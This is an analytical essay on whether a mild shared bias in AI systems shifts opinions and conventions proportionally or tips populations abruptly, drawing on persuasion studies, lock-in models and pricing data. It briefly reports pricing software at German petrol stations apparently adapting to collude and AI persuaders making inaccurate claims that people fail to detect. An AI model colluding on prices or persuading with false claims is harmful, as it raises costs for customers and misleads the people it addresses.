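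People and agents also may not form one population with one critical mass. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people developed shared ways of describing things, and so did pairs of LLMs. Mixed pairs shared fewer words and understood each other less accurately than pairs of people, even after the researchers prompted the LLMs to write descriptions of a similar length. If this holds more widely, an AI system's habits may spread more slowly among people than among its copies.

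*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) tested larger mixed groups in a similar game and varied the share of AI agents. The groups did not change steadily in one direction as that share rose. Forecasters therefore can't predict how mixed groups will behave by interpolating between all-human and all-AI groups, and most real populations will be mixed for some time.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

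Evidence from a real market is rarer. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the software adjusts prices using data such as past prices, competitor information and the weather. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on stations' margins.

The researchers had no record of which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Stations that adopt may also differ from stations that don't. To reduce this problem, they used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict adoption at each station.

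In an earlier version of the work, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In their 2020 draft, the increase was 9% in markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

The finding that margins rose only where every local rival had the software applies only to two-station markets, while the 9% is an average over all markets with more than one station. The data also does not show an agreement between companies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the results as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude, but the original researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved.

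The case only partly fits a coordination payoff. Using the software seems to pay better when the rival uses it too, but two stations gain nothing special by both avoiding it. The step from no effect to a large one happens within each of many small markets. Suppose stations in two-station markets adopt the software independently, and margins always rise by 28% where both have adopted it. If 20% of stations adopt, both stations use it in 4% of markets, and the average margin rises by about 1.1%. At 40% adoption it rises by 4.5%, and at 80% by 18%. Doubling adoption quadruples the effect, which isn't proportional, but the national average never jumps. Abrupt changes in small groups can thus add up to a smooth national curve, and national figures could hide them.

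Choice can also weaken the effect. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), experiment participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. Many did, but the researchers found only limited evidence that this raised prices. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The researchers add that real firms might adopt such algorithms more readily if they believed them profitable, so the true risk of collusion could be higher.

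### Which uses of AI reward matching

For any use of AI, we can ask what a user would lose if everyone else made the opposite choice. The answers in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| What the AI influences | What a user loses if others choose differently | Coordination payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats and protocols between AI agents | The agents can't work together | Strong |
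| Software libraries and file formats | Help from colleagues, compatible tools | Strong within a team or profession |
| Which app or network to join | Contact with people on the other one | Strong |
| Prices set by software | Possibly margin, if rivals undercut | Depends on how rivals respond |
| Public posts on contested topics | Approval from friends or followers | Moderate, and mostly within social circles |
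| Private opinions and secret votes | Little or nothing | Weak |
| Medical, tax or travel advice for one person | Nothing in most cases | None |

A jump is most plausible in the first three rows, and a mild shared bias has the most influence while a convention is still forming. New protocols for AI agents are an example, because developers are choosing them now and the agents themselves may soon do much of the choosing. The same bias probably wouldn't displace an established format with a strong payoff.

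Much of the research on AI bias concerns the lower half of the table, especially political opinion. But if people say in public only what their friends will accept, a tool that changes what everyone appears to think could tip public statements while private opinions move only slightly.

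## Forces that damp a shift

Whether public statements tip in this way also depends on what pushes them back. We can add damping to the formula for the social multiplier with one more number. Suppose that a collective shift of x points induces gx further points in the next round of reactions, while damping removes dx points. If an AI system's lean contributes s points directly, the next shift is s + gx − dx. The shift stops changing when this equals x, which gives:

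Steady shift = s/(1 − g + d)

The table shows the steady shift for a one-point lean.

| Gain | No damping | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 10 |

Damping of 0.2 makes little difference when the gain is 0.5, but it cuts the multiplier from 10 to about 3.3 when the gain is 0.9. At a gain of 1.1, an undamped shift would keep growing, but the damped shift settles at 10 points because the population now becomes unstable only when the gain exceeds 1 + d. As long as g and d are fixed, the final shift is still proportional to the lean.

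The gain g already includes some damping. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the stubbornness λ lowers g directly, so including it in d as well would count it twice.

### When damping comes too late

The formula assumes damping responds to a shift immediately. To see what a delay can do, we return to the population whose thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25. At first 3% of its members act, and a shared nudge of 0.10 is just enough to tip it. A round is the time people take to see what others are doing and respond.

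Participation reaches 18% after 10 rounds and 24% after 15, which would look like a slow trend, but it is 48% after 20 rounds and 81% after 22. If a developer removes the nudge after 20 rounds, participation falls back to 3%. If the developer waits until 21 rounds, when 62% are acting, participation still rises to 97% and stays there.

Damping that builds up gradually can also be too slow to make a shift settle. Suppose it depends on a running average of the shift, as when a company reacts to last quarter's complaints. With g = 1.1 and d = 0.2, the shift settles only if the average closes more than a ninth of its gap to the current shift each round. Otherwise it never settles, even though the formula still gives a steady value of 10 points.

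For each force that might damp a shift, we need to know how strong it is, how fast it acts, whether it works on a bias that nobody notices, and whether using AI weakens the force.

### Earlier opinions

People tend to return to what they already thought. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations changed how people felt about the two parties, but the researchers found no evidence that people changed their own positions.

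The pull is weaker on other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for 10 British policies. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% ended up supporting it. The conversations contained about 37 checkable claims each, and participants hadn't picked the issue themselves.

People's earlier opinions can damp a bias that nobody notices, because people can drift back to them without knowing they had been influenced. But someone who forms their first opinion on a subject while talking to an assistant has no earlier one to return to, and their attachment to that opinion then preserves any bias it took from the assistant. This form of damping should weaken as people more often learn about new subjects through AI.

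### How quickly persuasion fades

Even when AI systems change people's minds, much of the effect wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In a longer follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

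Changes in feelings may fade faster than changes in opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer towards them, but most of the gain disappeared within a week. Kim, Seckin and colleagues also found that nearly all the changes in feelings they had measured were gone when they repeated their survey at least four weeks later.

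If 40% of an effect survives four weeks and the effect fades at a constant rate, it loses about 20% a week. How much this damps a shift depends on how fast people influence each other. If one round of reactions takes a week, the loss per round, d, is about 0.2, enough to stabilise a gain of 1.1. If a round takes a day, as it might on social media, d is only about 0.03. A shift with a gain of 1.1 would then keep growing, and a gain of 0.9 would still have a multiplier of 7.6.

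An effect probably doesn't fade at a constant rate. If it lost 20% a week, less than 1% would be left after six months, far below the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that part of an effect fades within weeks and a smaller part lasts much longer.

The effect of a biased suggestion can fade even if nobody notices the bias. But fading works best against a single exposure, and people who use an assistant every week are exposed repeatedly. If each weekly use adds the same amount and a fifth of the total fades between uses, the effect builds up to about five times that of one use. This estimate is probably too high, since the tenth slanted suggestion on a subject is unlikely to move anyone as far as the first. Even so, fading only limits the effect of a persistent bias and doesn't cancel it.

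People who write with a biased tool may also keep its effects for longer. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found tentative signs that people who argued against their own side in a dialogue with an AI later became better at seeing the other side's perspective, and that this gain was more durable. The analysis was exploratory and needs a larger sample. But a tool that adds unfamiliar arguments to a user's own post may be more like this exercise than like listening to a chatbot.

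### Deliberate counter-reaction

People who think a chatbot is trying to manipulate them can argue back, stop using it or shift their views the other way. The experiment with ChatGPT and economists' consensus views showed that an AI system persuades less when people see it as politically biased.

This requires people to recognise the bias, which they are not good at. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. They also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A mild bias is even harder to spot than a false claim, and someone who wants to argue against it may ask an assistant with the same bias for help with the reply.

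Backlash is also hard to assign a single value of d. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) simulates debates with a form of backlash, in which an AI agent that rejects another's argument moves one step away from that agent's opinion on a seven-point scale. Under this same rule, opinions evolved differently depending on the language model behind the agents and on how often agents who disagreed met.

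### Rival AI systems

A competitor's system with the opposite bias could offset the first system's bias without anyone noticing either one. Simulations of competing campaigns give some idea of how well this works when the two sides are equally strong.

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated networks of 30 AI agents that wrote and revised opinions about eight claims. One campaign argued for the claim and another against it, each with enough budget for 250 messages to individual agents over 25 rounds. Eight rounds without campaigning followed. The researchers compared every run with one on the same network without any campaign, because the agents' opinions drifted even without one.

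Opposing pressures can keep average opinion close to where it would otherwise have been. On three contested claims, the campaigns pushed opinion in opposite directions, and their effects largely cancelled. One claim was that social media is a main cause of teenagers' worsening mental health. Each campaign alone moved average opinion on it by about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but together they had almost no effect.

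It did not preserve the range of opinions. Without campaigns, the variance of opinion fell by 29% to 45%, and every kind of campaign reduced it further. A population can therefore become more uniform even when its average opinion stays the same.

Timing also mattered, and the opposing campaign generally did best when it was active at the same time as the campaign it opposed. On the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, the campaign in favour gained 0.15 when it spent its budget early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.06 when both spent early. These differences are small, and most combinations had eight runs, though a smaller test on a second claim and another on a different network showed the same pattern.

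The effects of campaigns mostly persisted through the quiet rounds. When Nasim and Fay replaced the AI agents with numbers that moved 30% of the way back to their starting opinions each round, almost all of the effect disappeared over the same period. The agents were also instructed to give weight to their starting opinions, but this did not create the same pull. The persistence may reflect how language models behave more than how people do, since people's opinions do seem to drift back.

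The effect of rivalry also depends on which positions the competing models will argue. Nasim and Fay used a Claude model to write both campaigns. When it was told to argue that a childhood vaccine causes autism, it argued the opposite in 97% of its messages, so the population received two campaigns against the claim. That is a good outcome when the claim is false, but a shared bias would go unopposed if every company's model declined to argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that developers could tilt contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

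A second set of simulations, in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), placed AI agents in networks of 18 to 42 members copied from Twitter, and tested four models on 55 policy statements. The researchers measured each model's default view by asking it about the statement with no persona or discussion. A single persuader usually moved average opinion away from that default and towards the persuader's view, but with two opposed persuaders, average opinion ended much closer to the default.

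Competition between the two campaigns therefore offset the persuaders' influence but not the lean of the model that all the agents shared. People don't share a model, so their opinions have no such default to settle at. But in a population of agents, rival campaigns are no substitute for running the agents on different models. Even different models can't offset a bias they share, such as the reluctance in PowerBench to help AI agents gain power.

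### Facts, markets and developers

Some errors cause losses whether or not anyone suspects the AI system. If an assistant overestimates demand, a shop that follows its advice is left with unsold stock and will order less next time. Such losses are probably the most reliable form of damping for factual questions, but being slightly too favourable towards AI in schools causes no similar loss.

In a market, a mistake also hurts a firm mainly when its rivals don't make the same one. A firm that rejects good job applicants loses them to competitors, unless its competitors use a model that rejects the same people. A shared tendency can even be profitable, as pricing software seems to have been for German petrol stations with local competitors. People have even less contact with the facts if they stop checking things for themselves and ask the assistant instead.

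Developers can act faster than most of these forces. Removing one guideline from Grok's instructions eliminated most of its measured bias on abortion. But developers have to find the bias first, and users are unlikely to report one they can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems, since audiences do little to screen out false claims. They consider whether developers can keep up to be among the most important questions their results raise.

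Developers also train new models on what users write and prefer. If an earlier model has already influenced those users, the data meant to correct its bias will contain that bias.

### A model in which damping fails

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop. It defines lock-in as a set of beliefs becoming dominant and persisting while the alternatives shrink or disappear. It makes the most developed case that damping will be too weak.

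In one mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, everyone measures it again with some random error. The AI system learns the users' current estimates and how confident they are, combines this information and broadcasts the result. The users then combine this broadcast with their own measurements.

The users mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. So they count the same evidence twice, and the AI system then learns from the inflated result.

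Let λ₁ be the share of each user's stated confidence that the AI system accepts, and λ₂ the share of the AI system's confidence that each user accepts. (Neither is related to stubbornness.) If the AI system becomes one unit more confident, each user becomes λ₂ units more confident, and their reports then add (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units to the AI system's confidence. This product is the gain for one trip around the loop. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if:

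(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

Above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ only need to be slightly above 0.1, which means that each side discounts the other's confidence by almost 90%. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but add that it doesn't automatically hold for very large groups, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows.

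In this model, new measurements damp a shift, but above the threshold they again do so too slowly. They add to everyone's confidence at a steady rate while the recycled confidence grows exponentially, so new evidence counts for less and less.

However, "false" here only means not exactly right. The group settles on a weighted average of all its members' early measurements, and the random errors in those measurements largely cancel. With 100 users, equal trust in both directions and a loop gain of 1.1, the typical error is, by a rough calculation, about 2% of the error in a single measurement, so the group would be nearly correct but far too confident.

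The model also has no built-in bias. If we add one by making the AI system's own measurements one point too high, users in the same example end up about 0.09 points too high, and the figure is almost the same when the loop gain is 0.9. Crossing the threshold therefore hardly changes the size of the collective effect. But after somebody corrects the AI system, new evidence gradually removes the error below the threshold, while above it the error is permanent. So the model gives more reason to worry about irreversible effects than about sudden large ones.

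Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 agents opinions taken from a Reddit forum where people debate their views. In each round, the agents updated their beliefs after consulting an "authority" whose only information was the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average went from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

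No new facts entered these discussions, so the simulations left out the main source of damping in the mathematical model. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to test agents that receive new evidence. The same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played every agent and the authority. Nasim and Fay's agents drifted and lost diversity without any authority, so some of the convergence may come from the model's tendencies rather than the feedback loop.

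### What happened when GPT models changed

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in real conversations. WildChat is a public collection of chats from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. After removing many chats that looked automated, they analysed the remainder of about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over one year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned or implied and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on the same branch. If the tree has T concepts and the smallest branch containing concepts u and v has Tᵤᵥ, their measure is:

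Diversity = 1 − log(average of T/Tᵤᵥ)/log T

The average is over random pairs of concepts. Diversity is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers could study three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a GPT model, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4. The trend in diversity turned downwards each time. The researchers describe these changes as sudden but sustained drops, and take them as evidence of a loop in which models trained on newer human data reinforce users' ideas. They argue that most other influences change smoothly, so a sharp bend on the date of a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

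A new model version may refuse different requests, write in another style or be better at certain tasks, and any of these differences could change what people type. Users also respond to what the model has just said, so more uniform answers would make their follow-up messages more uniform even if their beliefs stayed the same. The timing can't distinguish these explanations from the effect of training on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

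The results are also less consistent than the main analysis suggests. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, only two of the six diversity measures showed a statistically significant decline, and one rose slightly. A separate analysis compared each of the most active 1% of users with their own earlier behaviour. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these declines were significant.

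Changes in who uses the website could also matter. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat had far more heavy users and automated requests than Copilot. Text generation rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations between March 2023 and August 2024. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits, and most of the change in the Copilot population came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

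A gradual change in the mix of users wouldn't by itself make a trend bend on a particular date. Hicke and Tomlinson also studied the form of conversations, such as their length and purpose, rather than people's values. Their findings still make it riskier to interpret a trend in WildChat as a change in individual people's thinking, or to apply it to the general public.

Over the whole year, users of GPT-3.5 Turbo discussed a wider range of moral, political and religious concepts, while users of GPT-4 discussed a narrower one. With greater use, diversity tended to fall among heavy users but rise among light users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more things to do with the model, and that light users who find it unhelpful may leave, which would change the average among those who remain.

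They call the relationship between lock-in and this kind of exploration an open problem. Diversity rose for a year on one of the two models, which would be hard to explain if a loop always overpowered damping. The bends after version changes are more likely if such a loop exists, but they also have several possible ordinary explanations, so they are only slight evidence that damping is weak.

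## The case for expecting proportional effects

A forecaster can also doubt that tipping is likely without measuring damping. Sceptics argue that researchers rarely find thresholds when they look for them, that people call almost any fast change a "tipping point", and that societies have come through countless shocks without jumping to a new state. Anyone who accepts these claims should expect a mild shared bias to have a roughly proportional effect, and the weak peer effects in the better-designed studies also suggest this. However, there are serious replies to each of these claims.

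### Looking for thresholds in ecosystems

Environmental rules often assume that an ecosystem can absorb a certain amount of warming or pollution and will change abruptly beyond it. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, checked this assumption against 4,601 measurements of how natural communities responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and habitat loss. The measurements came from 36 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. (Strictly there were 24, some of which the researchers split by type of pressure or response.)

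Thresholds should leave a recognisable pattern in pooled results. At low pressure, even sensitive ecosystems stay below their thresholds. At medium pressure, some have crossed theirs and others haven't, so their responses vary more. If the change is a jump between two states, the responses should also form two separate groups.

| What the researchers tested for | Meta-analyses that showed it, out of 36 |
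|---|---|
| Responses change as pressure increases | 23 |
| The variation in responses changes with pressure | 8 |
| That change in variation also looks like a threshold | 3 |
| Responses fall into two separate groups | 0 |

The three cases that looked like thresholds were the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on soil microbes. In the other five cases where variation changed, it either grew only at the most extreme pressure in the data or shrank. Weak pressures can't easily explain the result, because many of the experiments used pressures greater than ecosystems face today.

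The best reply comes from the same research team. According to *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, an account of the project by one of its members, reviewers objected that failing to find thresholds does not show that none exist, and asked how sensitive the tests were. The team then ran the tests on artificial data, where they knew whether a threshold existed. The tests worked almost perfectly on clean data, but with moderate noise the test for two separate groups failed. The test for variation also did much worse with noise, except when every simulated ecosystem had the same threshold.

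The paper leaves it unclear how bad this problem is. The main text describes detection as reliable only for nearly ideal data, but according to the methods section, two of the three tests were reliable as long as the noise was less than half the size of the signal. One of those two tests detects any change in response, so it can't tell a threshold from a gradual trend.

Whether three alarms in 36 datasets are evidence against thresholds depends on how many real thresholds the tests catch. As a rough calculation, suppose the tests raise a false alarm in 5% of datasets that have no threshold. If no ecosystem had a threshold, we would expect about two alarms. If every ecosystem had one but noise hid nine out of ten, we would expect about four. The actual count of three is slightly more probable in the second case, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. But if the tests caught half of all real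 thresholds, we would expect 18 alarms, and finding only three would rule out the idea that every ecosystem has a threshold.

In a 2021 reply in the same journal, critics argued that experiments and observations have found thresholds in many individual ecosystems, and that pooling the data hides them because each ecosystem's threshold is at a different point. Hillebrand and colleagues accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that they are typical, because a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish. Most of the studies in their data were not looking for thresholds, which reduces this problem.

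The experiments were also short, rarely covering more than tens of generations of the organisms involved. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets*, a special feature on longer records such as lake and sea sediments, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised after their environment changed. Hillebrand and colleagues reply that nobody could test for thresholds if every failure to find one were blamed on not waiting long enough.

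For social forecasts, this evidence applies mainly to averages over many separate populations. Pooled data can look smooth even if every ecosystem jumps at its own level of pressure, just as average petrol margins could rise smoothly while local markets jumped one after another. The finding therefore gives some support to forecasting a proportional average effect of AI across, say, thousands of workplaces. It is much weaker evidence about a single population that reacts to one total, such as the users of a platform that shows how many people have chosen each option.

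The mechanisms differ too. Unlike plants and fish, people benefit from following shared conventions, which could make them more prone to tipping than ecosystems. But they can also read about a trend and decide to resist it, which could make them less so. A likelihood ratio of between 1 and 1.5 in favour of proportional effects seems fair. Even a ratio of 1.5 would only lower a 25% probability of tipping to about 18%.

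### A loose term and a stricter definition

The sceptic's complaint about language is largely justified. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, searched for "tipping point" and 19 related terms and found nearly 9,500 publications from 1960 to 2016. "Tipping point" spread rapidly only after 2000, when Malcolm Gladwell published his bestseller *The Tipping Point*. They read 71 papers more closely and counted 23 distinct features in definitions of the term, and the definitions did not sort neatly by discipline. They warned that a tipping point in a lake may be quite different from one in a political institution, and that the shared name could hide this.

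Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that researchers have applied "tipping point" to things as different as ocean currents, clean energy prices, social cohesion and food waste. Some also say a "risk tipping point" occurs when people need a new way to manage a risk, as when the sea rises higher than a flood barrier can handle. This kind of change need not be abrupt or irreversible.

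Kopp and colleagues report that later evidence has led researchers to dispute even the original social example of tipping. In the 1950s, the political scientist Morton Grodzins described American neighbourhoods that "tipped" from overwhelmingly white to overwhelmingly Black once the non-white share of residents passed a certain level. Kopp and colleagues add that large social changes that seem abrupt often have causes that built up over decades.

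Loose definitions of tipping can also include proportional effects. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a definition from 2000 under which a small change in a system's properties can lead to a significant change. A population with a gain of 0.9 would meet this definition, even though its response to a shared bias is proportional and reversible.

Forecasters should be suspicious of long lists of social tipping points and shouldn't use them to estimate how often populations tip. But misuse of the term isn't evidence that real jumps are rare, because people can misuse a word for something that exists.

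Abrams and colleagues' definition partly addresses the complaint because it excludes some popular examples. In their view, the spread of smartphones involved feedback between users and was hard to reverse, but had no sharp threshold. This fits the smooth growth in mobile phone numbers that Michard and Bouchaud had found in five European countries. Abrams and colleagues also require a gain of at least 1, as the earlier models do.

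Kopp and colleagues also object that a single critical point may not exist. One review put the threshold for the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents somewhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of global warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run and survive in another, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path in both.

Abrams and colleagues accept that a fixed tipping point is an oversimplification. They describe a threshold as a surface whose position depends on several conditions. The Amazon rainforest, for example, might survive the loss of half its trees under some combinations of temperature, rainfall and fire, and collapse after losing a fifth under others. They also say that random fluctuations can tip a system from one stable state into another, which would explain why identical conditions can lead to different outcomes.

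The threshold model behaves the same way. Among the populations with an average threshold of 0.5, the nudge needed to tip them ranged from 0.016 to 0.286, depending only on how much people's thresholds differed. Stronger damping or a different starting point would also change the nudge needed.

This defence makes predictions of tipping hard to disprove, because if the threshold moves whenever background conditions change, someone who predicted a jump that never came can always blame a condition that nobody measured. The claim that a population can tip is much more useful with an estimate of the threshold.

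### Several equilibria in American high schools

Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, made such estimates for teenage smoking. They fitted Brock and Durlauf's conformity model to survey data on American adolescents from the 1994–95 school year, using high schools with at least 400 students. In the version discussed here, a student's inclination to smoke depends on age, grades and the share of smokers in the whole school. For each of 41 schools, the researchers calculated every level at which smoking could settle.

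Forty of the 41 schools had more than one possible level. The table shows three schools.

| School | Strength of conformity | Students who smoked | Levels at which smoking could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2% or 99.8% |
| 56 | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4% or 100% |
| 72 | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

In simulations of school 41, Bisin and colleagues weakened conformity by 3%, and smoking rose from 5.9% to 9.1%. When they weakened it by 5%, the two lower levels disappeared and smoking jumped to 99.8%.

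If these estimates are right, tipping is possible in ordinary American schools, which seriously weakens the sceptic's case. But there is good reason to doubt them. In 35 of the 40 schools, actual smoking matched the middle of the three levels, which in models of this kind is usually the unstable dividing line between the other two.

School 56, where 18.4% of students smoked, shows the difficulty. The gain in the conformity model is the strength of conformity times (1 − m²), where m is the share of students who smoke minus the share who don't. Here m is about −0.63, so the gain is 6.5 × 0.6, or about 3.9. This treats all students as alike, but accounting for differences in age and grades would not change it much. With that gain, one extra smoker in every hundred students would bring in nearly four more, and the school would slide towards universal smoking. One fewer would start a slide towards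 zero. It is hard to believe that most schools were at such an unstable point when the survey took place.

Few students smoke, even though the model estimates a strong pull toward conformity. For most schools, this implies that nearly everyone would smoke if left alone and that social pressure holds them back. Bisin and colleagues estimate that smoking would be about 70 percentage points higher on average without social influence, a result they call surprising. A simpler explanation is that the model overstates conformity, perhaps because students at the same school have other things in common. The researchers suggest that some of the estimated influence may reflect how rich or poor the surrounding area is.

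The data also come from a single school year, so nobody observed a school jump from one level to another. The study shows that ordinary data are compatible with several stable states, so smooth-looking data don't prove there is only one. But the study is only weak evidence that those states exist.

### What surviving past shocks can tell us

Sceptics can also point out that most habits and opinions didn't suddenly flip during past wars, recessions, fashions and scares. If thresholds were close, they argue, one of these shocks would have pushed people past them by now.

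Most everyday shocks are too weak to test whether a small shared bias would tip a population, because they hit people independently and mostly cancel out. Suppose a forecaster believes a certain population would tip at some shared nudge between 0 and 0.2, measured as in the threshold model, with every size in that range equally likely. Independent nudges with a typical size of 0.02 would move the average of a million people by only about 0.00002, so if the population doesn't tip, that rules out just the lowest 0.01% of the range. Even a hundred such shocks would rule out far less than 1%.

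Shared pushes are a better test, and they existed even before AI. National broadcasters, newspaper chains and advertising campaigns have given millions of people the same message for generations. Suppose the population has already received a shared push of 0.05 from the mass media without tipping. The threshold must then lie between 0.05 and 0.2, and an AI nudge of 0.02 can't reach it alone.

But AI may add to the older push instead of replacing it. The total is then 0.07, and the chance that the threshold lies in the added 0.02 is 0.02/0.15, or about 13%. The same nudge would have had a 10% chance of tipping the population if there had been no earlier push. The chance is higher now because the population did not tip under media bias, which rules out the lowest thresholds and makes each remaining one more probable. History is therefore much more reassuring when people use AI instead of an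 equally slanted newspaper than when they use both.

How much we can learn from the number of past shocks depends on whether the threshold moves. If it stays in one place, we learn nothing more by repeating a push of the same size. If it moves between pushes, as Abrams and colleagues would expect, each push is a new test. We can then use a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which puts it at about 1/(n + 2) after n trials. Fifty comparable pushes without a jump would suggest a chance of about 2% for the next one. But it is hard to decide which pushes are comparable. A newspaper's campaign usually faced rival papers and stopped at a border or a language, while one AI system can have the same lean in many countries.

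Societies do sometimes change suddenly. Banks have failed within days because depositors rushed to withdraw their money before everyone else did, which is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. Abrams and colleagues give the example of a disputed election that sets off the fall of an autocratic government after years of growing discontent. Even when a country survives such an episode, there may still have been a threshold.

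The historical argument is strongest for long-established matters on which people have often faced shared pressure, such as religious belief or party loyalty. It is weakest for conventions that are only now forming, such as the protocols between AI agents, most of which are too new to have a record of surviving shocks.

### Why an unknown threshold looks proportional

A forecaster who believes in tipping but doesn't know where the threshold lies should still expect a proportional effect on average. Take the forecaster who thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, and assume that crossing it moves participation by 90 percentage points, while stopping short of it does nothing. A nudge of size s crosses the threshold with probability s/0.2, so:

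Expected shift = 90 × s/0.2 = 450s

A nudge of 0.02 has a 10% chance of causing a 90-point jump, so the expected shift is 9 points. A nudge of 0.04 has a 20% chance of causing the same jump, so the expected shift is 18 points. Doubling the bias doubles the expected shift, even though each population either jumps 90 points or doesn't move.

This depends on the forecaster's beliefs about small thresholds. The table compares that forecaster with two others. One considers every threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 equally likely and rules out lower ones. The other thinks the threshold could be anywhere up to 0.2 but considers larger values proportionally more likely.

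| Shared nudge | Anywhere from 0 to 0.2 | Nowhere below 0.05 | Larger values more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| 0.02 | 9 points | 0 | 0.9 points |
| 0.04 | 18 points | 0 | 3.6 points |
| 0.08 | 36 points | 18 points | 14.4 points |

Only the first forecaster expects a proportional effect. For the third, doubling the nudge quadruples the expected shift. In general, the expected effect of a small nudge is close to proportional if there is a real chance that the threshold lies just beyond the population's present position and that chance doesn't change much over the range of nudges considered.

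The best version of the sceptic's case seems to be historical. A population that regularly experiences small shared pushes would already have tipped if its threshold were tiny, so the thresholds that remain are probably some distance away. On this argument, even if tipping is possible, a mild AI bias may have less effect in an old, frequently disturbed population than the proportional estimate suggests, while the effect of larger biases would rise more steeply.

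### When the spread matters for a decision

Suppose two forecasters both expect a nudge of 0.02 to shift a population by 9 points on average. One believes in proportional effects and is confident the shift will be about 9 points. The other believes in tipping and thinks there is a 10% chance of a 90-point shift and a 90% chance of none. The standard deviation of the tipping forecast is 27 points.

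If the harm from a shift is proportional to its size, the disagreement doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to remove the bias. Both forecasters expect the same harm, so they should be willing to pay the same amount to prevent it.

The disagreement matters when large shifts are disproportionately harmful. A profession might easily adapt if 9% more of its members relied on one AI system, but be helpless during an outage if 90% more did. If harm grows with the square of the shift, the proportional forecaster expects 9², or 81, units of harm. The tipping forecaster, who sees a 10% chance of the 90% shift, expects 10% of 90², or 810.

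Someone who mainly wants to protect close votes should worry more about proportional effects than about tipping. Suppose a professional association is voting on whether to let members submit AI-written reports, and 45% of them are in favour. A shift of a little over five points would change the result. On the proportional forecast, the bias almost certainly causes that change, while on the tipping forecast it has only a 10% chance of doing so.

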